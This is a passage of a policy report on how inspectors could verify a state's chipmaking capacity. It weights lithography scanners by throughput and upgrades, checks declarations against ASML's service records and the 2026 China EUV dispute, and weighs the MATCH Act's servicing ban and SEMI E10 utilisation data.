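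Inspectors would also have to count imported stacks, including those inside finished chips. In August 2025, Patel, Xie and Bennett described a network that exported chips with HBM to China, where buyers desoldered the stacks and reused them. A month later, Patel and colleagues believed this route had closed but thought there could be others. To use memory that arrives this way, the importing state needs no TSV tools or stacking bonders, only machines to mount it beside a new processor.

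## Adjusting the count for upgrades and newer models

The number of scanners in a country changes more slowly than the number of bonders, but the scanners' total output can rise even when their number stays the same. A chipmaker can replace an old model with a faster one, or pay ASML to speed up a machine it already owns. A list that treats all scanners as equal would not show either change.

### How much faster scanners have become

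Cutress (2019) reported in *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime* that ASML's EUV scanners went from little more than 10 wafers an hour in 2014 to 170–175 in 2019. The figures for individual models are harder to compare. According to ASML's *A 20-year dream becomes reality*, throughput rose from 125 wafers an hour on the NXE:3400B to 170 on the NXE:3400C, but the next model, the NXE:3600D, had a nameplate speed of only 160.

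The 3600D was in fact faster. ASML had quoted the earlier models' speeds at a dose of 20 millijoules per square centimetre, but it quoted 160 wafers per hour for the 3600D at a dose of 30, which takes longer to deliver. The table compares the models at the same dose, using the speeds that Maas and colleagues gave for the two oldest. The last two rows assume that ASML still uses 30 millijoules as its reference.

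| EUV model | Published wafers an hour | Dose behind that figure (mJ/cm²) | Wafers an hour at 30 mJ/cm² | Speed relative to 220 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3400B | 125 | 20 | 112 | 0.51 |
| NXE:3400C | 170 | 20 | 135 | 0.61 |
| NXE:3600D | 160 | 30 | 160 | 0.73 |
| NXE:3800E, original specification | 220 | 30 | 220 | 1.00 |
| NXE:3800E, newer configuration | 230 | 30 | 230 | 1.05 |
| Scanner with 1,000-watt source, around 2030 | 330 | 30 | 330 | 1.50 |

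The NXE:3800E appears twice because its speed has changed under the same name. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, gives 230 wafers an hour. On ASML's July 2026 earnings call, finance chief Roger Dassen said the machines shipping in the second half of the year would have the 230-wafer configuration (StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026)). A declaration that gives only the model name therefore leaves the speed uncertain by almost 5%.

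In February 2026, ASML announced a 1,000-watt light source, which it expects to allow about 330 wafers an hour around 2030. At that speed, a scanner finishes a wafer every 10.9 seconds, compared with 16.4 seconds at 220 an hour. If exposure takes half of the present cycle, a brighter source alone would have to cut exposure from 8.2 seconds to 2.7 to save those 5.5 seconds, which would take three times as much light. The new machines will probably also need faster stages, the moving platforms that carry the wafer and the mask. In that case, an older scanner that received only the new source would gain less than 50% in throughput.

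Immersion scanners have improved more slowly. ASML specifies 250 wafers an hour for the NXT:1965Ci, 275 for the NXT:1980Di and NXT:2000i, 295 for the NXT:2050i and 330 for the NXT:1980Fi. The fastest is 32% faster than the slowest, while EUV speeds nearly doubled between the 3400B and the 3800E. Dose affects immersion scanners' speed less, because their lasers supply plenty of light and the speed of the stages is usually the limit. The NXT:1980Fi is the fastest of these machines but not the most precise, and export controls treat the NXT:1980 family more leniently than the NXT:2050i. Inspectors who used the control bands as a guide to capacity would therefore wrongly rank the NXT:2050i above the NXT:1980Fi.

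ASML expects the wafer capacity it adds each year to grow faster than the number of machines it ships. It plans to ship about 65 ordinary EUV scanners in 2026 and about 85 in 2027, an increase of 30%. Dassen said the capacity added would rise by about 45%, so counting only machines would miss a third of the increase. He attributed the difference to newer models, since the last 3600Ds ship in 2026 and the 2027 machines will be 3800Es and a few of a faster successor, the F model.

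### Upgrades to machines already installed

ASML builds its scanners from modules, so it can upgrade a machine at the customer's site without replacing it. It also refurbishes old machines, and it wrote in its 2019 review that almost every lithography system it had ever shipped was still in use. A national list will therefore include machines of very different ages, some of them much faster than when they arrived.

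Demand for upgrades is strong because many fabs have run out of clean-room space but can still speed up the scanners they have. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said on the July call that the company offers upgrades for every version of its ordinary EUV and immersion scanners, and that customers were asking for more of them sooner. ASML plans new upgrade products for 2027 and 2028. Fouquet expects new scanners to go mainly to 2-nanometre production and later to 1.4, while many upgrades go to earlier generations. Those include the 3-nanometre process used for the latest AI processors, so upgrades could raise AI chip output sooner than new machines do.

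ASML reports upgrade sales together with servicing. The combined figure was €2.0 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (ASML, 2025). It rose to €2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and €2.8 billion in the second (ASML, 2026). It reached €3.29 billion in the third, according to *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026). That is nearly two-thirds more than a year earlier. Servicing grows as more EUV machines come into use, so upgrades don't account for all of the increase, but Fouquet singled them out as surprisingly strong, according to trend.at's *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (2026).

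These totals can't be converted into wafers without a price per upgrade, but the second quarter allows a rough comparison. Sales that quarter were almost €300 million above ASML's forecast, mostly because of additional upgrades. That is about the price of one new EUV scanner. If extra throughput costs the same from an upgrade as from a new machine, the unexpected sales added about one scanner's worth of capacity worldwide. If upgrades are cheaper per extra wafer, which seems likely, they added more.

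An EUV scanner becomes faster if its source delivers more light or its stages spend less time between exposures. A hardware upgrade might replace the stage motors, parts of the laser, or the device that fires the tin droplets. A software upgrade might let the stages accelerate harder, shorten the measurements before each exposure, or switch on a feature that the hardware already supports.

ASML doesn't appear to publish installation times for individual upgrades. In 2019, Cutress reported that EUV scanners were available about 75% of the time on average, but about 85% where customers put off the frequent updates. Updates therefore took about a tenth of all hours, or nine days a quarter. The machines were immature then, and a current upgrade may take much less time. Even then, the 3400C's modular design had cut the time to replace a defective mirror from 48 hours to between eight and ten,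 short enough to fit between two visits by inspectors.

Chipmakers lose production during long stops. If an upgrade takes nine days and makes the scanner 5% faster, the scanner needs about 180 days to make up the lost wafers. Chipmakers therefore have good reason to combine upgrades with planned maintenance, so a stop alone would give inspectors little evidence of an upgrade.

An inspector could notice a new laser module, which usually stands on the floor below the scanner, and compare its serial number with the declaration, but a software upgrade would leave no visible sign. Timing a batch would do little to reveal a small upgrade, since 25 wafers take 409 seconds at 220 wafers an hour and 391 at 230, and a slight change of dose could hide the 18-second difference. Taking finished chips apart wouldn't reveal an upgrade that affects only speed. Even between the E and F models, ASML intends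 customers to see a faster machine with no difference in image quality or overlay.

The scanner's own exposure records are better evidence of an upgrade. If its highest daily total jumps after a stop and stays higher for months, someone has probably upgraded it. A new resist or product can cause the same jump, so inspectors would still have to ask what changed.

### The scanner-equivalent count

Inspectors can allow for these differences by weighting each machine. The scanner-equivalent count is the sum

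S = Σ nₘ × Rₘ / R_ref,

where nₘ is the number of machines of model m, Rₘ is the throughput of that model in its declared configuration, and R_ref is the throughput of a reference model. With the 3600D as the reference, a 3600D counts as 1 and a 220-wafer 3800E as 1.375.

The next table applies this to 20 scanners. The wafer figures come from the same capacity formula as before, with 20 EUV exposures per wafer and no downtime.

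| Speed of each of the 20 scanners | Scanner-equivalents (3600D = 1) | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| 160 wafers an hour | 20 | 116,800 |
| 220 | 27.5 | 160,600 |
| 230 | 28.75 | 167,900 |
| 330 | 41.25 | 240,900 |

Going from 160 to 220 wafers an hour adds 37.5% to capacity, and going from 220 to 330 adds another 50%. The fab would then have just over twice its original capacity, but the list would still show 20 scanners. Some of this increase would probably require replacing machines one for one, since ASML has not said that it can upgrade a 3600D to the full speed of a 3800E.

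A mixed fleet shows why the dose matters. Suppose a state has five 3400Cs, eight 3600Ds and seven 3800Es, and inspectors use the 220-wafer 3800E as the reference. The total is

5 × 0.61 + 8 × 0.73 + 7 × 1 = 15.9.

If the inspectors used the 3400C's old specification of 170 wafers an hour, they would get 16.7 and would give the 3400C more weight than the newer, faster 3600D.

Even weights based on one dose are exact only at that dose. Suppose again that a 220-wafer 3800E spends half of its cycle on exposure, and that a fab uses 60 millijoules instead of 30. If the 3800E's whole speed advantage comes from brighter light, it would be 1.5 times as fast as the 3600D at the higher dose. If the advantage comes entirely from faster stages, the ratio would be only 1.25. The standard weight of 1.375 is midway between these, so it could be off by about 10% either way. That error is tolerable for a ceiling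 that already uses generous assumptions, but it could matter in a dispute over whether a state has exceeded a cap by one machine.

Prices provide a rough check on the weights. Dassen said that the average price of ASML's scanners has risen closely in line with their throughput, because customers paid for productivity and got improvements in overlay and imaging at no extra charge. If a scanner was declared at 160 wafers per hour but sold at the price of a 230-wafer-per-hour machine, the declaration would warrant a follow-up. But ASML now has more freedom to raise prices, so the relationship may weaken.

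Other classes of tool need weights too. In 2025, ASML shipped its first scanner for advanced packaging, the TWINSCAN XT:260, which it says is up to four times as productive as existing machines. It is neither an EUV nor an immersion scanner, so the definitions proposed for those classes would leave it out. A packaging plant that replaced four older machines with one XT:260 could keep its output the same while its count fell by three.

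### High-NA machines

Weighting by throughput alone badly undercounts High-NA EUV scanners. In September 2026, ASML said that its first production model, the EXE:5200B, had reached 135 wafers an hour and would later exceed 180, according to 凤凰网's *ASML：High NA EUV累计曝光超135万片晶圆，10台客户系统投运* (2026). At 135 wafers an hour, it would count as only 0.61 of a 3800E, which processes 220. But its wider aperture lets it print in one exposure a layer that would take an ordinary EUV scanner two or three, so the weight also has to include the number of exposures it replaces.

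| Ordinary EUV exposures replaced by one High-NA exposure | Weight at 135 wafers an hour | Weight at 180 wafers an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.64 |
| 3 | 1.84 | 2.45 |

In the fab with 20 scanners at 220 wafers an hour and 20 exposures per wafer, replacing four ordinary exposures with two High-NA ones leaves the ordinary scanners with 16 exposures per wafer. They can then support about 200,000 wafers a month, 25% more than before. The fab needs just over four High-NA machines to keep up. Those four add as much capacity as five more 3800Es would, but weighting by throughput alone would count them as about two and a half.

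The higher weight applies only to layers that would otherwise need several exposures. Once a fab has enough High-NA machines for those layers, another one can only take over single exposures, which it prints more slowly than a 3800E. Inspectors would need to know which layers the fab prints on the machine, not just that it owns one. 凤凰网 also reports ASML's hope that High-NA will reduce the number of metal layers in advanced chips. If it does, fabs would also skip the deposition and etch steps for those layers, a saving that no scanner weight could represent.

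For now, High-NA machines have little effect on national counts. Huang (2026), in *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker*, counts ten machines in operation at four customers, with three more on their way or being installed. Intel uses High-NA in volume production for selected layers of its Panther Lake processors, according to Evertiq's *Intel Foundry and ASML report High NA EUV production milestone* (2026). Most of the other work still seems to be testing and research. Customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on High-NA machines by the end of 2025 and more than 1.35 million by September 2026. If the two figures cover the same machines, ten scanners averaged about 12,000 exposures a month each over that period, an eighth of what their rated speed would allow.

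Chipmakers still have to decide whether High-NA scanners are worth their price. On the July call, an analyst cited TSMC's view that they are too expensive, and Fouquet replied that the cost advantage would come as the platform matured. Their weight in the count will keep changing in any case. High-NA optics halve the area a scanner can print at once, so each wafer needs more fields, and ASML hopes to recover some of the lost time with larger masks. TechSpot's *ASML targets 2033 for High-NA EUV with larger masks* (2026) puts the expected productivity gain at 40%.

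### Gains that the weights leave out

A fab can also get more wafers from its scanners without changing their rated speed, for example by using a more sensitive resist, which needs less light. If a fab reduced its dose from 60 to 45 millijoules this way, a 3800E that spends half of its cycle on exposure at the reference dose would go from 147 to 176 wafers an hour, a gain of 20%. The weight would stay the same, because ASML would still specify the machine at 30 millijoules.

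Higher availability has a similar effect. The rise from about 75% in 2019 to about 90% in later figures added 20% to the hours an EUV scanner could run. Ordinary EUV machines have little left to gain, but High-NA machines have more. Their availability was 84% in September 2026, and ASML is aiming for 90% by the end of the year and eventually 93%.

Process engineers can also find ways to use fewer exposures per wafer. Cutting the number from 20 to 18 lets the same scanners process 11% more wafers. Combined with the better resist and a rise in availability from 88% to 93%, this would increase capacity by about 41% without changing the scanner-equivalent count. That is slightly more than the gain from moving from the 3600D to the original 3800E.

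Newer processes often need more EUV exposures per wafer, which offsets some of the gain from faster scanners. Fouquet said that DRAM makers are replacing immersion multipatterning with single EUV exposures, which uses up EUV capacity and frees immersion capacity. For advanced processors, the midpoint of ASML's forecast range for 2030 is 27.5 EUV exposures per wafer. At that level, a scanner running at 330 wafers an hour would support only about 9% more wafers than a 220-wafer-an-hour machine does with 20 exposures. A fab that kept making today's 3-nanometre chips would get the full 50% increase. How much an upgrade matters for an agreement therefore depends on which chips the fab makes.

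### Capping capacity instead of machines

A treaty cap on the number of machines would give every state a reason to make each one as fast as possible. The shortage of clean-room space already has this effect.

Capping scanner-equivalents removes most of that incentive. With the 3600D as the reference, a state limited to 20 scanner-equivalents could keep twenty 3600Ds, fourteen 220-wafer 3800Es, or nine 330-wafer machines. It could still modernise, but it would have to give up older scanners. The drawback is that states would bargain over every weight. A state would prefer models whose weights are too low, and it might ask for a new scanner with its speed limited in software. Because software can restore the speed later, inspectors should weight each machine by the fastest configuration its installed hardware allows.

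These adjustments work only if states declare the configuration of each machine, which is the least burdensome of the possible remedies. But a declared configuration is correct only until the next upgrade, so states would also have to report upgrades as they happen. The threshold for a report should be low. Raising 20 scanners from 220 to 230 wafers an hour changes each by less than 5%, but together the upgrades add as much capacity as 0.9 of a 3800E. The 1% threshold in the Dutch export rules would suit a declaration if it applied to the total gain since the last report. Otherwise, a state could install a series of 0.9% upgrades and report none of them.

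Revising the weights once a year would be a poor substitute for these reports. If a state upgraded all its scanners from 160 to 220 wafers an hour just after a revision, inspectors would underestimate its capacity by 27% until the next one. Annual revisions are more useful for factors that change across the industry, such as the typical dose, the availability of High-NA machines, or the number of ordinary exposures that each High-NA exposure replaces. A revision could also put a state over its limit even if the state had changed nothing, so the state would need time to adjust. The reference model should stay fixed. If inspectors switched from the 3600D to the 3800E, a fleet counted as 27.5 scanner-equivalents would be counted as 20, and a comparison between years would show a reduction even though the fleet hadn't changed.

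The best arrangement is probably a cap on scanner-equivalents with a fixed reference, supported by declared configurations and prompt notice of upgrades. Inspectors would account for resist, availability and exposures per wafer separately, using exposure counters and process records to update their estimate of how many wafers one scanner-equivalent can support. The main remaining gap would be unreported upgrades, but ASML should know about most of them because it sells and often installs them.

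## Checking the declared list against equipment vendors' records

Because ASML sells and services its scanners, it should know where most of them are. Inspectors could therefore compare a state's declaration with a list the state didn't write. The comparison works best for EUV scanners and less well for older or simpler tools. It also becomes less useful if the vendor stops servicing its machines.

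### What a vendor knows after a sale

The contract and shipping papers for a new scanner give its serial number, original configuration, buyer and delivery address. The vendor's engineers then spend months assembling and testing it in the customer's fab, so the vendor knows where the scanner was first used.

Later evidence comes mostly from servicing. ASML has about 10,000 customer support employees for the thousands of machines in its customers' fabs. It keeps spare parts near those fabs and can meet more than 99% of requests for parts within 24 hours. ASML can presumably identify the machine that needs a part from the order, and it can identify a scanner from a software licence if the licence activates an option on that scanner alone. It also uses diagnostic data to predict faults and monitoring software to look for lost productivity.

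Vendors' records go out of date at different rates. A delivery address may be ten years old, while a service report shows where a machine stood on a given day. Remote diagnostics can show that a scanner was running an hour ago, although a network connection doesn't prove which building it was in. A machine in storage may produce no new records.

*Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026) is a pseudonymous account by someone with 30 years in lithography. It reports that immersion scanners generate machine data that the fabs running them can't see, and that ASML uses the data to improve its designs. A fab would find it hard to falsify data it can't read, but it could still disconnect the machine.

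Chipmakers generally don't tell equipment vendors their recipes, yields, mask patterns or wafer starts for each product, and a fab may restrict what data leaves its network. A vendor's engineer can repair a wafer stage without knowing which chip is on the wafer. The contracts that govern this access are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much ASML sees at any particular fab. Inspectors can confirm a scanner's location without the withheld information, but they would need some of it to estimate how many AI chips the scanner helps to make.

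The table compares the main classes of tool. Apart from ASML's statements about EUV, most entries are judgements.

| Question | EUV scanners | Immersion scanners | Deposition and etch tools | Bonders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the sales records? | ASML | ASML, Nikon and Chinese makers | Large foreign firms and Chinese makers | Several firms in Asia and Europe |
| Could a fab run them without the vendor? | Probably not for long | Possibly for years, with stored parts and local engineers | Often | Older models probably, the newest HBM models less easily |
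| Could a fab move them without the vendor? | No, according to ASML | Probably, with difficulty | Yes | Yes |
| Would the vendor notice a lost connection? | Yes, according to ASML | Probably, if the fab normally allows one | Unclear | Unclear |

ASML offers to relocate customers' machines, providing planning, engineers and rented tooling. It says customers have no alternative to this service for EUV scanners. It doesn't appear to have said the same of immersion scanners, so a determined fab could probably move one itself. ASML also trains customers' engineers to troubleshoot and maintain its machines, so even an honest fab may do some repairs that don't appear in ASML's records.

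Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron don't appear to have made public claims like ASML's about tracking their machines. They have many more machines to track than ASML does, and a fab can move a single chamber from one frame to another. Their records are probably much better evidence of where a tool was delivered than of where it is now. Bonder makers may know more about their newest machines, since even SK hynix depended on Hanmi's service staff to keep its bonders running. An older bonder that runs on parts already in stock would leave far fewer records.

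### The dispute over an EUV machine in China

In April 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick met ASML's leaders and raised the possibility that one of its EUV scanners had reached China. According to TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026), ASML wrote a denial for American officials in response, headed "No Indication of Any ASML EUV System in China". Bloomberg obtained a copy and reported the dispute on 19 June.

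In the document, ASML counted 314 EUV machines in use worldwide and 26 decommissioned ones, none of them in China. It said it could automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity" across the fleet, and that customers could not remove or transport a machine without ASML's involvement because of the special handling required.

ASML publicly denied ever shipping China an EUV machine, or any component, module or equipment specially designed for one, according to *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The company argued that a 180-tonne machine that needs constant servicing could hardly be moved, let alone run, without its knowledge. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) reports that some industry observers ridiculed the American suspicion for similar reasons, since the machines travel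 in huge cargo planes and need extensive installation and calibration.

Senior American officials, speaking anonymously, said they believed ASML was not acting in good faith. They claimed to have evidence that it had shipped specialised transport equipment and other EUV-related components to China. They declined to show it to Bloomberg because it was sensitive, and they did not say they had proof of an EUV machine operating there. The Commerce Department did not answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had such proof. Gore-Langton adds that the United States had voiced similar suspicions before without producing evidence. By early December 2026, neither side appeared to have published anything that settled the matter.

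ASML's totals are plausible. It had shipped 181 EUV scanners by the end of 2022, so a total of 340 in spring 2026 implies about 160 more in three and a third years. That is about 48 a year, which matches the number reportedly in its 2025 accounts. But this check could easily be off by several machines, so it can't settle the accusation, which concerned only one.

The 26 decommissioned machines would be easier to divert than the 314 in use, because a machine that is already switched off needs no servicing and ASML can't detect a lost connection from it. Inspectors would have to trace each of the 26, including its optics and light source, to rule out diversion. Counting machines also doesn't resolve the allegation about components. ASML's denial covers parts "specially designed" for EUV, but the officials may have meant more general equipment that an EUV project could also use.

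A full declaration would have made the dispute easier to resolve. Inspectors with the serial number and address of all 340 machines could have visited every one, because TSMC has more than half of the world's EUV scanners and a few large chipmakers own most of the others. If they had found all 340, any other machine would have had to be missing from ASML's own records or built from parts.

### Finding listed machines and unlisted ones

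Inspectors can fairly easily confirm that listed machines are where a state says they are. Suppose China declared the 350 immersion scanners that @lithos_graphein estimates are operating there, and inspectors visited 150 at random. If one entry gave a false location, they would have a 43% chance of finding it. With five false entries, their chance of finding at least one would be about 94%.

Vendor records would help inspectors decide which scanners to visit. They could give low priority to a scanner that ASML's engineers repaired at its declared address last week, and visit those for which nobody had ordered a part in a year. A state could order parts for a scanner it had moved to avoid a visit, so inspectors should still choose some visits at random.

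Searching for unlisted machines requires a different calculation, because inspectors can't visit an address they don't have. The number of a vendor's machines that a state should declare is

machines shipped to it + second-hand arrivals − second-hand departures − confirmed scrappings.

For example, if ASML shipped 120 scanners to a state, six more arrived second-hand, four left and inspectors confirmed the destruction of two, the state should declare 120. If it declares 117, three are missing, and inspectors can identify them by the vendor's serial numbers. Inspectors would then know that the declaration is false, but not where the missing scanners are.

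The calculation can fail if a machine is smuggled across a border. If a broker buys a scanner in a third country and secretly brings it into the declaring state, that state's own figures will still balance, and the gap will appear in the third country's list. The vendor's records must therefore cover all its machines worldwide, and every country that has any must declare them. An agreement between only the United States and China would leave out Taiwan and South Korea, which have most of the world's advanced fabs.

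Each vendor's records also cover only its own machines. Inspectors would need records from both ASML and Nikon for immersion scanners, and from at least half a dozen firms for bonders.

### Resale, storage and intermediaries

Storage is the easiest way for a machine to disappear from service records. Benchmark.pl's *Chiny wykupiły maszyny na zapas. Mogą mieć ich setki* (2026) says China has reportedly bought up to 90 ASML machines a year and put them in warehouses. The American Enterprise Institute also estimates that China bought 90 immersion scanners in 2024, so the figure may reflect purchases rather than the number in storage. ASML's records could help to separate the two. A scanner that ASML delivered but its engineers never installed is probably still in its crates, unless someone else has learned to install it. Inspectors could therefore estimate the stockpile from the gap between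 deliveries and installations, without access to the warehouses.

Resales are harder to track. Most old scanners are still in use, and the buyer of a used machine may not need ASML's help to get it working. A firm that can't buy legally may also buy through one that can, as CNAS warned about China's barred chipmakers. ASML's records would then show the intermediary as the owner until an engineer visited or a request for a part came from an unexpected address.

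Independent servicing widens this gap, because a fab that maintains its scanners with local engineers and copied parts has no reason to contact ASML. Such servicing is probably more common for older scanners than for the newest ones. An agreement could reduce the problem by requiring independent service firms to report the serial number of every scanner they work on. A state that controlled such a firm could stop it from reporting, but would then also have to hide the firm's engineers and invoices.

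Dismantled machines are the hardest to trace. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a Chinese project to build an EUV scanner had salvaged components from older ASML machines and obtained others on secondary markets, sometimes through intermediaries that concealed the final buyer. A vendor might record a machine stripped for parts as scrapped, or still list it at the fab that sold it. This is a good reason to keep a machine on the declared list until there is proof that its main modules have been destroyed.

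### Machines that no Western firm has sold

The same project produced machines that don't appear in any Western sales record. According to the Reuters report, a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had completed an EUV prototype in early 2025. It generated EUV light but had not produced working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If this machine starts production, ASML could still truthfully say that it has no EUV machine in China.

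Chinese-made immersion scanners may matter sooner, since some were due at Chinese fabs in 2026. @lithos_graphein thinks China will take much longer to make immersion scanners as good as the restricted ones, and rejects estimates that it could do so by 2030. According to @lithos_graphein, Nikon's scanners are as good as ASML's, yet even Nikon can't get them into advanced fabs. But Nikon has to compete with ASML for customers, while a Chinese fab that can't buy from ASML might accept a worse machine.

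Such machines would affect a declaration long before they threatened ASML's business. The MATCH Act, the export-control bill before the US Congress, would focus on tools that China can't make in sufficient volume, defined as 75% of demand from the countries the bill targets. Far fewer undeclared machines could make a declaration misleading. Ten undeclared immersion scanners, each processing 275 wafers an hour like a common ASML model, could support up to 59,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres. That is more than SemiAnalysis' estimate of SMIC's entire advanced capacity at the end of 2025. Even at half that speed, they could support about 30,000.

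To find these machines, inspectors would need the Chinese toolmakers' production records, visits to their factories, or evidence from suppliers. Photoresist sales records could provide such evidence, because every exposure uses photoresist, whoever made the scanner. @lithos_graphein notes that most photoresist comes from Japan. If a fab bought enough for twice as many exposures as its declared scanners could make, inspectors would have reason to look for undeclared scanners. But stockpiling could also explain the purchases, and Chinese-made photoresist would not appear in the Japanese records.

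### What a service ban would do to the records

Vendor records are most useful while the vendor keeps servicing the machines. The MATCH Act would largely end servicing of immersion scanners in Chinese companies' fabs. The U.S. Senate version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), would require a licence to service listed equipment, with a policy of denying applications. Its definition of servicing includes remote work, diagnosis, testing, software updates and training. The remote connection ASML uses to see that a scanner is running would therefore probably count as servicing, even if ASML never repaired anything.

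The controls would cover immersion scanners and TSV tools throughout China, and all applicable equipment at companies including SMIC, CXMT, Huawei and Hua Hong. The Senate text appears to exempt existing foreign-owned fabs from the countrywide controls. ASML would then still be able to monitor the scanners in those fabs, but not the ones that matter most to an agreement on Chinese AI chips.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) is somewhat looser than the Senate text. It would also require a licence for servicing at key fabs, but with a presumption of denial, which leaves officials more discretion, and the law would expire after five years. Allies would have 240 days, rather than the Senate text's 150, to adopt equivalent controls before the United States extended its own to their companies. Both texts allow one extension. If Congress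 passed either version at the end of 2026, the controls on ASML would probably follow between late May and late October 2027.

The MATCH Act has bipartisan support. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that the executive branch has not substantively updated its controls on chipmaking equipment since December 2024. The sponsors want to close what they regard as a loophole for servicing, according to the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill in April, and supporters later tied it to the annual defence bill. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, says it is too broad and needs amendment. On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Congress might not consider it until 2027.

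The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November, citing sovereignty and economic risks, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). It insists on deciding for itself what Dutch companies export to China. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in December (Faisal, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*, 2026). Trade minister Sjoerdsma was due in Washington that month to argue against it. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export restrictions by consultation. Up to $9 billion in ASML sales is at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

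@lithos_graphein objects for a different reason. If ASML had to abandon the 350 immersion scanners in China, worth over $25 billion, the Chinese toolmaker Shanghai Aishengna could service them, take them apart and collect their machine data, from which it would learn how to develop its own scanner. The ban may change less than this suggests, since Chinese firms already own the scanners and could take some apart today. But ASML's presence makes that harder to do unnoticed, and the ban would give Aishengna access to a whole working fleet instead of a few old machines.

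The immediate effect on a declaration would be that ASML's list stopped being updated. ASML would still have each scanner's serial number, original configuration and last known address, so inspectors could calculate how many Western-made scanners China should have. But they could no longer use service visits to confirm where the scanners were, or ask ASML which were running. A ceiling on chip output would be less affected because it already assumes that every machine is in use, although upgrades by local firms could eventually make it too low.

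How much this loss matters depends on how long the scanners would last without ASML. If most of them failed within a year, China would make fewer advanced chips, as the bill's supporters intend, and inspectors would have less to monitor. If local engineers could keep them running for a decade, the ban would leave much of China's capacity in place and remove the best outside source of information about it. Chinese firms have had years to stockpile parts, so rapid failure seems unlikely, but no public evidence shows how long they could keep the scanners running.

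An agreement could instead make servicing a reward for declaring machines. ASML would service listed scanners at their declared sites and refuse parts and software for unlisted ones. A state would then lose output by hiding a scanner, and each service visit would update the records. This would conflict with a policy of denying all licences, so Congress would have to include an exception. At the least, the exception should let vendors keep a read-only connection and confirm serial numbers, neither of which would help a fab make more chips.

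### Who would hold the records

The Dutch government already has some of the information, because export licence applications normally name the buyer and the goods. But its files on immersion scanners are incomplete, because ASML needed no Dutch licence for those it shipped to China before the controls of 2023 and 2024. Only ASML has the full list, and Nikon has the equivalent for its own machines.

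Vendors couldn't freely give these lists to an inspectorate. Their contracts probably require them to keep customers' information confidential, and a chipmaker could sue over a disclosure that revealed its expansion plans. China's Data Security Law of 2021 also forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A treaty would need each country that makes or uses the tools to pass matching laws that protect vendors from such lawsuits and require them to report.

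It would be safest for vendors to report only what an inspectorate needs: each machine's serial number, model, configuration, last confirmed location and date of last contact. The inspectorate doesn't need diagnostic data, which could reveal how a fab runs its process. The vendor could keep that data and answer specific questions about a machine under investigation.

A rival state would have good reasons to distrust even this limited list. China would see ASML as a company under American pressure, whose sales the Dutch government has already restricted. It might suspect ASML of omitting scanners in the United States or Taiwan, or of telling foreign intelligence services what its engineers see in Chinese fabs. The United States has shown that it won't accept ASML's word either, since officials in the June dispute rejected a count from the company's own monitoring.

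Neither state would have to take ASML's word if inspectors used its list only to decide where to look. The vendor and the states would each submit a sealed list, and the inspectorate would open them together so that nobody could change an entry to match another list. Inspectors would then visit the site of each discrepancy. Finding a scanner with a matching serial number would provide evidence that doesn't depend on ASML's honesty. The same procedure would have to apply to machines in every participating country.

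Checking the declared list against vendors' records would not protect a state against a false accusation. If ASML listed a scanner that had never existed, the state couldn't produce it and would struggle to prove it wasn't hiding it. Suppliers' records could help, because every scanner needs its own set of projection optics. The German firm Zeiss makes these for ASML, so the number of sets it delivers should equal the number of scanners ASML has built, plus spares and replacements. Zeiss is not fully independent, because ASML owns a minority stake in its chip-optics business, but inventing a scanner would require false records at two companies in two countries.

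Using service engineers as a source could also drive them out. If fabs believed that every repair visit was an inspection, they might restrict the engineers' movements, disconnect their machines or switch to local service firms. To avoid this, the inspectorate could rely on records that vendors already keep for commercial reasons and send its own staff to check the machines. Vendors' engineers would then report nothing directly to the inspectorate, and a fab that expelled them would lose its fastest source of parts and repairs.

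## Measuring how much of the installed capacity is used

Vendors' records can help show that a scanner exists and where it is, but not how much its owner uses it. Inspectors checking a state's declared output against its machines therefore need to know how many hours the machines ran and on which products. The unused hours show how far the state could raise its output without buying more machines.

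### Six states of a machine

The chip industry has a standard for recording these hours, SEMI E10, first published in 1986. It sorts every hour of a tool's life into one of six states. Pomorski's *Major Revision Update for SEMI E10 Specification* reports that toolmakers and chipmakers use the standard to set performance requirements when they negotiate purchases and service contracts, so most large fabs probably already collect the data. The table applies the six states to an invented scanner over a 730-hour month.

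| State | Meaning | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Productive | Processing production wafers, including rework | 394 |
| Standby | Able to run, but waiting for wafers, an operator or a mask | 213 |
| Engineering | Running experiments | 50 |
| Scheduled downtime | Planned maintenance and setup | 43 |
| Unscheduled downtime | Repairs, and waiting for repairs | 30 |
| Non-scheduled | The fab doesn't plan to use the tool, for example during a shutdown | 0 |

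The first three states make up the scanner's uptime, which is 657 hours. Its availability is 657/730, or 90%, and its utilisation is 394/657, or 60%.

Another fab could report a different utilisation for the same scanner. FabTime (2009), a newsletter from a fab software company, notes that E10 doesn't define availability in terms of the six states. FabTime leaves engineering time out when it calculates utilisation, which gives 394/607, or 65%. A declaration should therefore give the hours in each state and let inspectors work out the percentages.

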